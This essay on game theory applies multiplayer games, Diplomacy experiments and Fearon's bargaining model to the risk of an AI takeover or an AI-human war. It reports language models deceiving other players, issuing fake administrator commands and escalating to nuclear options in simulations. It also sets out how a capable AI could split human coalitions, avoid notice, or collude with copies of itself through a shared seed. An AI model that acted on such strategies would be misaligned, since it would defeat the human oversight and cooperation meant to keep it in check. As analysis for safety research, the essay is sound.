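Now suppose two of the players toss a coin many times beforehand, write down the results, and both follow the list. They always match each other, so neither can be the odd one out. The third player matches them in half the rounds and loses two pennies in the other half, an average loss of a penny per round. Even a superintelligence playing against two children could not do better, because nobody can predict the list without seeing it.

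The three players' gains still add up to zero, but two of them can now profit together at the expense of the third. In effect, the pair becomes one player in a two-player game worth minus one penny a round to the outsider. With three or more players, each can guarantee only what they could get if all the others combined against them, which may be very little.

Even when nobody colludes, three or more players can each follow an equilibrium strategy without being in equilibrium together. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, the points at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are in equilibrium, and so is any other evenly spaced set, such as 1, 5 and 9. If one player picks 12 from the first set while the others pick 5 and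 9 from the second, the players at 9 and 12 are only three hours apart instead of four. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, so each side in such a game can work out its strategy alone.

### How much a lead is worth when others can combine

Coalitions also change the value of having the most resources. Suppose three parties hold 45, 30 and 25 of the 100 votes in a parliament, and a majority requires 51. No party can win alone, but any two can win together.

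The Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures each party's power in such a vote. Imagine the parties joining a coalition one at a time. The party whose votes first bring the total up to 51 is the pivotal one. A party's index is then:

index = number of joining orders in which the party is pivotal / number of possible orders

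Three parties can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Total after one party | Total after two | Pivotal party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 30, 25 | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| 45, 25, 30 | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| 30, 45, 25 | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| 30, 25, 45 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| 25, 45, 30 | 25 | 70 | 45 |
| 25, 30, 45 | 25 | 55 | 30 |

Each party is pivotal in two of the six, so each has an index of one third. The largest party therefore has no more power than the smallest, even though it has nearly twice as many votes.

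A bigger lead doesn't change the largest party's index until it has as many votes as the others combined. If the votes are 49, 30 and 21, each party's index is one third, because the two smaller parties can form a majority with 51. At 50, 30 and 20 they no longer can, so every winning coalition has to include the largest party, and its index rises to two thirds. With 51 votes it can win alone, and its index is 1.

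An AI system could therefore have more money, computers or weapons than any single rival and still be no more powerful than the weakest of them, provided the rivals can combine. But a system with few resources could also matter a great deal to two larger human rivals if its support would decide which of them wins.

The index treats every order as equally likely, so it leaves out skill at making deals, which could matter a lot here. Suppose the winning parties share a prize of 100. If two parties split it evenly, the one left out can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The newly excluded party can then make a better offer. No agreement is stable, because under any split at least one winner gets 50 or less, and the outsider can offer that winner more and still keep something. A player who is quicker to see the next deal, or better at persuading others to accept it, should therefore be on the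 winning side more than its share of the time.

### Six-player poker

Pluribus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, showed that a machine can do very well without a theoretical guarantee. It learned by playing against copies of itself, starting from random moves. After each practice hand, the training program reviewed one player's decisions, calculated how much better or worse the alternatives would have done, and made the better choices more likely in later hands. Training took eight days on a single 64-core server, cost about $144, and produced a rough strategy for the whole game.

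During a match, Pluribus improved on this strategy by searching ahead. A search that treats the opponents' strategies as fixed can settle on something predictable, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. Pluribus therefore allowed every player four ways of continuing the hand: the rough strategy, or one of three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. Before each bet, it worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that the bet would reveal little about its actual cards.

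Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than $1 million in their careers, took turns playing in groups of five against one copy of Pluribus. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. With a $100 big blind, that is $4.80 a hand, a very high rate against professionals. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the true rate could plausibly be from about zero to 97. In a separate experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15.

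Poker is easy for a strong player in one respect, because the rules forbid the other players to gang up. The professionals also played under aliases, without knowing who else was at the table. The copies of Pluribus couldn't collude either, since they didn't know whom they were playing and never adapted. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), suggest that learning from self-play may have been enough in poker only because the game gives players so few chances to cooperate.

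### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers just before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, of which 18 are enough to win. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then all issue orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies are very valuable, but the rules don't make anyone keep a promise.

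Earlier, researchers used self-play to train a program that became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. The same approach did poorly in games with several people, even when nobody could talk. The style learned through self-play didn't fit what human allies expected. This is good evidence that skill at beating one opponent may not carry over to a game that requires partners.

Meta's program Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues entered in an online league in 2022, avoided the problem by staying close to human play. To predict what each player would do, it assumed that they were trying to maximise:

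expected score − λ × distance from typical human play

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Cicero predicts that players will behave as people usually do in that position if λ is large, and that they will do whatever benefits them most if it is small. Typical behavior depends on the conversation so far, so a promise to retreat raises Cicero's estimate of the chance of a retreat. A big enough reward for breaking the promise lowers that estimate again.

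Cicero then chose the orders that would do best against the moves it predicted. A language model trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games wrote messages to fit those orders and the ones Cicero was trying to get the recipient to give. Filters blocked messages that were nonsense or would have revealed too much. Cicero was mostly honest because its messages followed its real plans for the turn.

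Over 40 games, Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five, it ranked second, behind one human, so it was very good but did not dominate.

Cicero also went unnoticed. The league warned users on its website that some games might include AI, but nobody told the players that one of their opponents was a program. No player suggested in a message during the games that they had realised, although one voiced a suspicion afterwards. The five-minute limit on each turn's negotiation probably helped, because people in a hurry also send odd messages.

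### What won Cicero its games

Some researchers doubted from the start that conversation contributed much to Cicero's success. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* quotes one of them, Gratch, who noted that experts had rated about a tenth of Cicero's messages as inconsistent with its plans or the state of the game.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured persuasion in 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero. Before each round of talks, the human players wrote down the orders they intended to give, and the researchers compared these with their final orders. They counted a player as persuaded if the player made a move that somebody had suggested and that was not in the original plan. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent for people's attempts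 to persuade each other. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, so its strength seems to have been in moving its armies and fleets.

A further test without people had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other, with three copies able to send messages and four silent in each game. Copies that sent messages about moves averaged 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random old messages, and the margin of error included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that communication played no clear role in Cicero's win rate. But the test is weaker evidence about games with people, who might well refuse to work with a player that sends nothing or sends nonsense.

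The players in the 24 games knew a computer was taking part and became good at spotting it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their guesses about who was Cicero scored 0.58 after the first turn of moves and 0.81 by the end. They suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than they did. By their own account, they also lied more to Cicero, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it, compared with 2 per cent of those to each other.

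Cicero won despite all this, but games rarely included enough people to stop it. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, or about four of the seven in a typical game, and would have won about 14 of the 24 games if everyone had been equally skilled. The result shows that Cicero played better than the people did, but not what six people would do to one machine they had identified.

Still, the persuasion figures matter to the argument about AI takeover, because a machine may not need extraordinary powers of persuasion to get ahead in a contest that depends on allies. Cicero was less persuasive than its opponents and won anyway, perhaps because cooperating with a competent and fairly honest neighbour was often in their interest.

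Programs can also now learn tactical play from less data. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model that beat Cicero with 1.5 per cent as much training data. The games were Diplomacy without conversation, played only by programs.

### Four players with secret goals

Cicero was a specialised system. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people with general-purpose language models in a game they designed to make negotiation matter more than calculation.

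Four players fight over 12 territories on a simplified map resembling the one in Risk. Ten form four regions, one in each corner, and the other two are chokepoints that control movement across the board. Players see only the territories they own or border. Each player's secret goal is to control two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so at least two of the four players always want the same land, without necessarily knowing it.

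On each turn, a player places new troops and can then attack, with dice deciding the losses. The player can also open one private conversation of up to eight messages and send up to two troops to reinforce another player's territory. Deals are not binding. In one game, the yellow player hid a conflicting goal from blue, allied with both blue and green, and persuaded blue to attack green. Blue then betrayed yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive blue, accepted its help for several more turns, and then betrayed it to win.

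Forty students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three AI opponents drawn from six models. AI players then took the human seat in the same 82 starting positions. People won 41.5 per cent of their games, a mixed pool of the six models won 22.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, won 44.6 per cent. With four players, an equal share would be 25 per cent. People were clearly better than the pool, which included some weak models, and level with Gemini. The human players had learned the rules for the study and had received no advice on tactics, so they were not experts.

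People and models got their results in different ways. The reference agents closed a deal in 94.0 per cent of their negotiations and Gemini in 96.0 per cent. People closed deals less often, though the paper gives their rate as 73.5 per cent in its introduction and data table and 83.5 per cent in its results section. In the deals people made, they accepted the opening offer without a counteroffer 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.8 per cent for Gemini.

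The terms were lopsided too. For every 100 deals, people promised troops about 6 times and were promised them about 35 times, while Gemini promised troops 52 times and was promised them 27 times. People kept 65.4 per cent of their commitments and Gemini kept 77.7 per cent. According to the abstract, people were significantly less reliable than the models, but the gap between people and the reference agents, which kept 70.2 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Gemini gave away far more than people did and won as often, so it presumably made up the difference elsewhere, perhaps on the battlefield.

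A second language model read Gemini's private reasoning and judged that Gemini had been deceptive in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, so it was not simply an honest partner that people could exploit. No comparable figure exists for people because the researchers couldn't read their private thoughts.

The remaining experiments involved only AI players. In 162 games, the researchers gave one agent a new restriction or some short advice and left its opponents unchanged.

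| Change to one agent | Win rate | Difference from no change statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| Shut out of all negotiation | 12.3% | Yes |
| Told to stick to one partner | 16.7% | No |
| Told to demand better terms | 30.9% | Yes |
| Told to ask for troops | 30.9% | Yes |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | Yes |

When one agent couldn't talk while the other three kept making deals with each other, its chance of winning fell by nearly half, though it still won about one game in eight. It was the same model with the same armies, and it lacked only access to partners. This is the best measurement available of how much isolation reduces a player's chance of winning.

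The advice experiments suggest that the models were bargaining well below their ability. A couple of sentences of advice raised an agent's win rate by around 10 percentage points without improving the underlying model. Results from models that agree too readily could therefore understate what the same models would do if trained or told to be tougher. Part of the benefit must also come from the opponents' trustfulness. It is unknown whether the advice to deceive would work against people, who already bargain harder.

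### Language models against each other

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play Diplomacy with full negotiation, and used it to compare models without human players. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak model. The tested model's score combined the years it survived, the supply centres it held and a bonus for an early win.

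Larger models tended to do better. In the 2025 version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 41.2 points, and the small model gemma-3-12b scored lowest, with 29.4. Roughly 25 points of any score come from surviving to the end, so the relative gap is wider than it looks. The scores do not show how much of the gap came from winning concessions in talks and how much from better moves.

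A separate experiment tested negotiation alone. All six other powers began by regarding Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Mistral-Small, another weak model, played the other six. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 improved some of the relationships, mostly by lying or apologising. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved very little. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini made almost no progress with honest or dishonest arguments, and succeeded only with a fake administrator's command that ordered the recipient to obey. Across the experiment, fake commands of this kind worked 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for lies.

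So a more capable model could weaken a hostile coalition that a less capable one could not. But success meant only that another power changed its rating of Turkey from "enemy" to something milder, not that it changed sides. The fake command also exploited a weakness specific to language models, much as the ring attack exploited a weakness in KataGo.

Strong relationships may also hold a player back. When nobody could negotiate, o3 beat the model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with negotiation its lead shrank to 0.65, which could be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 tended to avoid taking territory from players it had friendly relations with.

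Evidence from other multiplayer games is thinner. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind runs with Kaggle, ranks language models by how well they play both roles. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on 22 January 2026. The models played only each other, so the ranking does not show whether they would deceive people. Game Arena's poker tournament that February was also for AI players only, and it used two-player poker.

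Rankings like these can mislead. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition among 944 AI agents that included Secret Mafia, a six-player game related to Werewolf. A small group of agents made so many invalid moves that others could rise in the ranking by outlasting them, with little strategic skill. Game Arena may not have this problem, but ranking high against other AI agents is weak evidence of skill at deceiving people.

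### Uniting against a leader, and dividing the opposition

Only some of these contests put AI players against people. The table compares their results with the equal share each player would get if all were equally good.

| Contest | Players | Result | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, 2019 | Pluribus and 5 professionals | Pluribus gained 0.048 big blinds a hand | 0 |
| Diplomacy, 2022 | Cicero and 6 people | Cicero scored 25.8% | 14.3% |
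| Diplomacy, 2024 | About 4 copies of Cicero and 3 people | Cicero won 83% of games | 59% |
| Cooperate to Compete, 2026 | 3 language models and 1 person | The person won 41.5% of games | 25% |

None of these contests had a majority of players who knew which player was the machine and could combine against it. The poker players couldn't cooperate, the league players in 2022 didn't know about Cicero, and the people who knew about it in 2024 were usually outnumbered. The hope that humanity would unite against a dangerous AI system therefore rests mainly on coalition arithmetic and history, with little support from experiments.

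In the AI-only games, Duffy and colleagues found that other players' ratings of a power usually fell as its army grew, which is what we would expect if players turn against a leader. They did not measure whether the others then attacked it together. However, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours despite building a large army, so a skilful player may be able to grow without provoking the usual reaction.

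How easily a group can unite depends on how many of its members have to act. Suppose five governments each have an independent 90 per cent chance of doing their part. If all five are necessary, the plan works 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the time. If any three are enough, it works 99 per cent of the time. When each government is only 50 per cent reliable, a plan that needs all five works 3 per cent of the time and one that needs any three works 50 per cent of the time. But if any one government could shut the system down alone, the chance of success is still 97 per cent. Safeguards that one party can trigger are therefore much more robust than those that need everyone. Embargoes are fragile because a single country that keeps selling computers to the system may be enough to defeat them.

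A leader that wants to divide its opponents needs to win over only some of them. Suppose one side has 40 per cent of the resources in a conflict and six others have 10 per cent each. United, the six are ahead by 60 to 40. If two of them change sides, the leader is ahead by 60 to 40, because each defection both weakens the coalition and strengthens the leader. Conquerors who recruited local allies relied on this effect.

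The experiments give some support to the idea that a capable machine could do the same, but most of that support comes from games against other machines. Weak language models fell for lies and fake commands. People were more suspicious of Cicero than of each other, and it persuaded them only half as often as they persuaded one another. They also had reason to fear that an ally would eventually turn on them. Cooperate to Compete captures this risk quite well, because only one player can win and must beat its allies to do so. A government thinking of siding with a powerful AI system would have to ask what the system would do once it no longer needed help.

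There is better evidence for passing unnoticed, because Cicero did so for 40 games of Diplomacy. Players don't form a coalition against an opponent they haven't noticed, however strong it is. But Cicero's opponents were not looking for a machine, and players who were looking for one in 2024 soon became quite good at identifying it. A system that tried to take power in the real world would also have to hide its growing resources, whereas everyone in Diplomacy can see them on the map.

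If several AI systems are involved, it matters a great deal whether they act as separate players. Rival systems with different aims could help people by keeping each other in check, while copies of one system might act more like a single player. In the three-player coin game, two people have to meet beforehand to write their list. Two copies of a program that start from the same random seed would generate the same list without exchanging a message. A person playing against them would lose a penny a round and see no sign of an agreement.

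## Conflicts in which both sides can gain or lose

War destroys lives and property that both sides would have preferred to keep, so both would be better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. This makes war a mixed-motive conflict, unlike matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In mixed-motive conflicts, a capability advantage sometimes harms the side that has it and sometimes helps both sides.

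### How foresight can lose a game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. Suppose one driver is a machine and the other a person. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the machine's payoff first.

| | Person swerves | Person goes straight |
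|---|---|---|
| Machine swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Machine goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the machine can predict perfectly what the person will do, and the person knows this. If the machine foresees the person going straight, it swerves, getting 2 instead of 1. If it foresees the person swerving, it goes straight and gets 4. The person therefore gets 4 by going straight and 2 by swerving, so the person goes straight and the machine swerves.

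If neither driver can predict the other, and we treat the ranks as amounts, they are in equilibrium when each goes straight half the time. Each driver's average payoff is then 2.5, and they crash in a quarter of their games. Perfect foresight lowers the machine's payoff from 2.5 to 2 and raises the person's from 2.5 to 4. It also prevents crashes, so their combined payoff is higher.

"The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves", a chapter of political scientist Steven Brams's 1983 book *Superior Beings*, examines all 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, one player's omniscience guarantees the other player's best outcome and a worse one for the omniscient player. The paradox is therefore uncommon, at least among very simple games. How often it matters depends on how many real conflicts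 resemble those six, and Brams has argued that even the Cuban missile crisis fits another game better than Chicken. In *Superior Beings* he describes his results as conceptual guides without empirical support.

The person wins at Chicken by committing first. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain bargaining power by giving up some of its own options, as long as the other side can see this. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an attacker has to expect a fight. A driver would normally need to do something equally drastic, such as visibly locking the steering wheel, but against a perfect predictor a private decision to go straight is enough.

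A machine that is smarter in every way could escape this trap, so the title of Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken* is too strong. The machine could hide its foresight, because a person who thinks it is only guessing has no reason to expect it to swerve. It could also commit first, for example by handing the car to a simple program that can only go straight and showing this program to the person. And if it could predict how the person would respond to each of its possible policies, as well as which move the person will make, it would see that a driver known never to swerve gets 4.

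But if both drivers lock their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash. A faster machine gains by committing only if people notice the commitment in time and believe it. They might not believe that a machine able to rewrite its own code has bound itself. People can also commit, through laws, treaties or simple automatic responses, and none of these requires them to be as clever as the machine.

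Brams's own solution is to let the players change their moves after their first choices. Each player then has to consider how the other would respond to a change, and this can make it stable for both to swerve. The solution suits a trade war, where either government can drop a tariff later, but it doesn't help when the first collision is fatal.

Foresight also helps in some other mixed-motive games. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) describes a paradox of altruism that an omniscient player could not fall into, in which players who each try to get the best outcome for the others leave everyone worse off.

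### A theorem against superhuman machines

In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (later retitled *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*), Ismail (2022) claims to prove that under certain conditions no superhuman general AI can exist. The theorem covers finite games in which a human and a machine can both see everything that has happened so far. One outperforms the other if it has the higher expected payoff when they play repeatedly and swap roles. Ismail calls a machine superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average.

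He makes three assumptions about the human. The machine cannot copy the human's brain, so it cannot always predict the human's choices (freedom of the mind). The human can read the machine's code and learn its strategy (access). The human then picks whatever strategy earns the human the most against the machine's strategy (rationality).

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue it. Whoever stops gets two points more than the other player, but the combined total grows by two points each time someone continues. In a game with ten turns, a player who stops on the first turn gets 2 points and the other gets 0. A player who stops on the sixth gets 7 and the other gets 5. If neither player stops, the first player gets 12 and the second gets 10.

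On the tenth turn, the second player should stop, because stopping gives them 11 points and continuing gives them 10. The first player can foresee this and should stop on the ninth turn, for 10 points instead of 9. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so perfectly logical players stop on the first turn, with 2 points for the first player and 0 for the second. Real people rarely stop that early in long games, and they earn far more by continuing for a while.

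If the machine nearly always stops at once, it earns less than ordinary people and fails the third part of the definition. If it continues, a human who has read its plan stops one turn before it would and finishes two points ahead. The machine then no longer counts as superhuman, because a human has outperformed it in one game.

The proof works if the machine follows a fixed plan, but it can fail if the machine randomises. Suppose the machine moves first and continues until the seventh turn, where it stops with 60 per cent probability and otherwise never stops. A human who knows this plan can win 7–5 by stopping on the sixth turn. Playing on gives the human 6 points if the machine stops on the seventh turn and 11 if it doesn't, for an average of 8.0. The machine gets 8 or 9 points respectively and averages 8.4. (If the machine moves second and does the same on the sixth turn, it averages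 8.2 to the human's 7.8.) Because Ismail defines rationality as maximising one's own payoff, his rational human plays on and finishes behind on average. For the theorem to hold, there must be a different game, or a human who cares more about beating the machine than about scoring well.

Even a repaired theorem would have little bearing on a war. The definition is so demanding that a machine fails to meet it by losing one parlour game by two points, even if it wins at everything else. Ismail acknowledges that the result fails without access, because the human might guess the machine's strategy wrongly. A hostile system would be unlikely to share its plans. Even with the code, people can't read a strategy directly from a large neural network. They would have to run a copy and watch what it does, as the researchers who beat KataGo did.

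### Why sides fight when a deal would be better

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders would ever go to war, given that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50 per cent chance of taking the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives one of them between $30 and $70 and the other the rest.

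More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, both prefer a deal to war whenever A's share is between:

p − a and p + b

This is the bargaining range. If A is a machine with an 80 per cent chance of winning, the range rises to $60–$100. So a machine that would probably win a war may not need to fight one, because it can get most of the prize by negotiating. Better bargaining could also get it $95 instead of $65, even if its military strength stayed the same.

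A range always exists under these assumptions, so Fearon gives three possible reasons why the sides sometimes fail to agree on anything inside it.

One is private information that each side has an incentive to misrepresent. If both sides are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff to get a better deal. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already dismissed such warnings, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

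The sides may also be unable to commit to a deal. Both might prefer a particular agreement to war, but one would later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority could prevent that.

The last reason is that the sides may be disputing something that can't be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this less convincing, since the winner can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere. The sides could also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, which brings back the problem of commitment.

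*War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly random.

### What greater intelligence would fix

Fearon distinguishes disagreements caused by secrets from those caused by limited reasoning. Two sides with the same information can still judge their chances differently because war is complicated and one side analyses it badly. Greater intelligence on both sides should reduce this second kind of disagreement.

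An accurate estimate of each side's chances is less helpful if only one side has it. Suppose a machine and a group of people are in dispute over $100, and war would cost each side $20. The machine correctly puts its own chance of winning at 60 per cent, while the people put it at 10 per cent. The machine won't accept less than $40, and the people won't offer more than $30. They fight, although any deal giving the machine between $40 and $80 would have been better for both.

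Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan's army had much better intelligence about both sides' forces, and its chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise, but it couldn't convince Russia of its strength. The Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

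An AI system could face the same difficulty. It might prove its strength by revealing a flaw in the software that runs a power grid, but people would then repair the flaw. If people knew it was an excellent liar, they would have good reason to distrust even its honest warnings.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war. There has been no previous war of this kind to learn from, and a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory. People may also struggle to predict how a neural network will act in an unfamiliar situation, or how well weapons built to kill people would work against software. Goldstein suspects that many leaders would regard AI systems as tools and put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. Such leaders might see no need to negotiate.

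Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He says far stronger systems would have little reason to bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants. In Fearon's terms, such a system would have a close to 100 per cent chance of winning and would lose almost nothing by fighting, so the smallest offer it would accept would be nearly everything.

### What a fast-growing AI makes worse

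Better reasoning doesn't solve the commitment problem. In Fearon's examples of it, both sides are fully rational and know everything relevant, but they still fight.

A large advantage from striking first is one cause of war. Suppose two equal sides are fighting over $100, and each has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks by surprise and a 30 per cent chance if the other side does. If fighting costs each side $20, a surprise attack is worth $50 to either side. Only a fifty-fifty split would leave neither side with a reason to attack, and if surprise were worth slightly more, no split would. Fearon doubts that this alone causes many wars, but he thinks it makes other causes more dangerous by narrowing the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. A first-strike advantage would matter a great deal if either people or an AI system could disable the other in minutes.

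A shift in power is probably the greater danger. Suppose people and an AI system divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. The system has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and an 80 per cent chance next year. War costs each side $20, and whoever wins a war now takes the money in both years. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20, or $120, to the people. If they keep the peace, the system can give them at most $100 this year. It would have no need to give them anything next year, because a war then would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20, or nothing, to them. The people do better by attacking now, since peace would bring them at most $100 over the two years.

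Both sides would do better under a deal that gave the people $140 over the two years than by going to war now. The AI system would get $60 from the deal and only $40 from war. But it would have to hand over at least $40 of the people's share next year, when nothing could force it to.

Over a longer period, even a small shift can be enough. Fearon shows that the declining side attacks when:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

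Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and from the next period onwards, c is the declining side's cost of war as a fraction of one period's prize, and δ is how much a side values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, c is 0.2 and the rising side's chance of winning is 30 per cent now, a permanent increase to 34 per cent causes a war. The declining side attacks because it expects that it would otherwise have to accept a much worse peace, not necessarily because it fears being attacked later.

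Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such shifts with AI. Developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He notes that rational sides may be able to reach a bargain when the change is gradual, so sudden jumps are the most dangerous. A machine that improved itself quickly might also provoke an attack it could have avoided by improving more slowly, provided people could see how fast it was improving.

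Some deals would change the balance of power between people and an AI system. The system becomes weaker in every later dispute if it agrees to an off switch, and people become weaker if they agree to let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in either case, because even a limited right to self-improvement gives the system some extra power.

He also worries that a war would be hard to limit. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human armies get some of this confidence from shared boundaries such as rivers or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI system may have no civilians or territory to protect, and its data centres may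 be inside human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more accurately, capping their growth, trading with AI systems and perhaps giving them territory or a role in democratic politics. Better measurement and a cap fairly directly address the causes of conflict he identifies. Giving AI systems territory and property is riskier, because they could later use these resources to fight. He is right that trade gives both sides more to lose, but people would need to be confident that they could still defend themselves if the relationship broke down.

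### Language models in a security dilemma

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how language models behave in a game where each player chooses every round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player was to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Games lasted at most ten rounds, but the models normally weren't told this.

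Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games of each of four versions, for 320 games in total. The versions were a basic game, one with three players, one in which players were told there would be exactly ten rounds, and one in which they could send public messages.

| Version | Games ending in war | Wars that began in round 1 | Wars in which more than one player attacked |
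|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Known end | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

Knowing when the game would end had the same effect as perfect logic in the centipede game. Some models reasoned that attacking would be best in the tenth and last round, therefore also in the ninth, and so on back to the first. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version, went to war in all 20 of these games. The reasoning was sound, but when both players attacked at once, they did worse than two naive players who left each other alone.

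Non-binding messages made war less common. Gemini's war rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent and GPT-5 Mini's from 75 to 30 per cent, but GPT-5's fell only from 95 to 90 per cent. GPT-5 sometimes proposed that a player who wanted to attack should announce it a round in advance, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack. It also sometimes announced that it was attacking immediately.

Over all four versions, GPT-5 had wars in 96.3 per cent of its games, Gemini in 85.0 per cent, GPT-5 Mini in 75.0 per cent and Sonnet in 32.5 per cent. GPT-5 had wars in a larger share of its games than the smaller GPT-5 Mini. Two models are too few to show that capability causes war, but the result is evidence against the idea that a better model will automatically be more peaceful.

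The instructions may have encouraged attacks. They ranked the results of a single round but gave no numbers, so players couldn't calculate whether several rounds of peace were worth more than one successful attack. Chupilkin also warns against treating the models as stand-ins for states. The experiment is better evidence of whether each change makes these models more or less likely to attack than of how often anyone would really go to war.

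### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used a richer game in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell when this had happened.

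King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports threats of nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of the scenarios. According to the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game and both did in 95 per cent, but these signals included alerts and posturing. All-out nuclear war was much less common. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to it.

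Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly. This is a serious failure in a mixed-motive conflict, where a side can gain far more from a small concession than it gives up.

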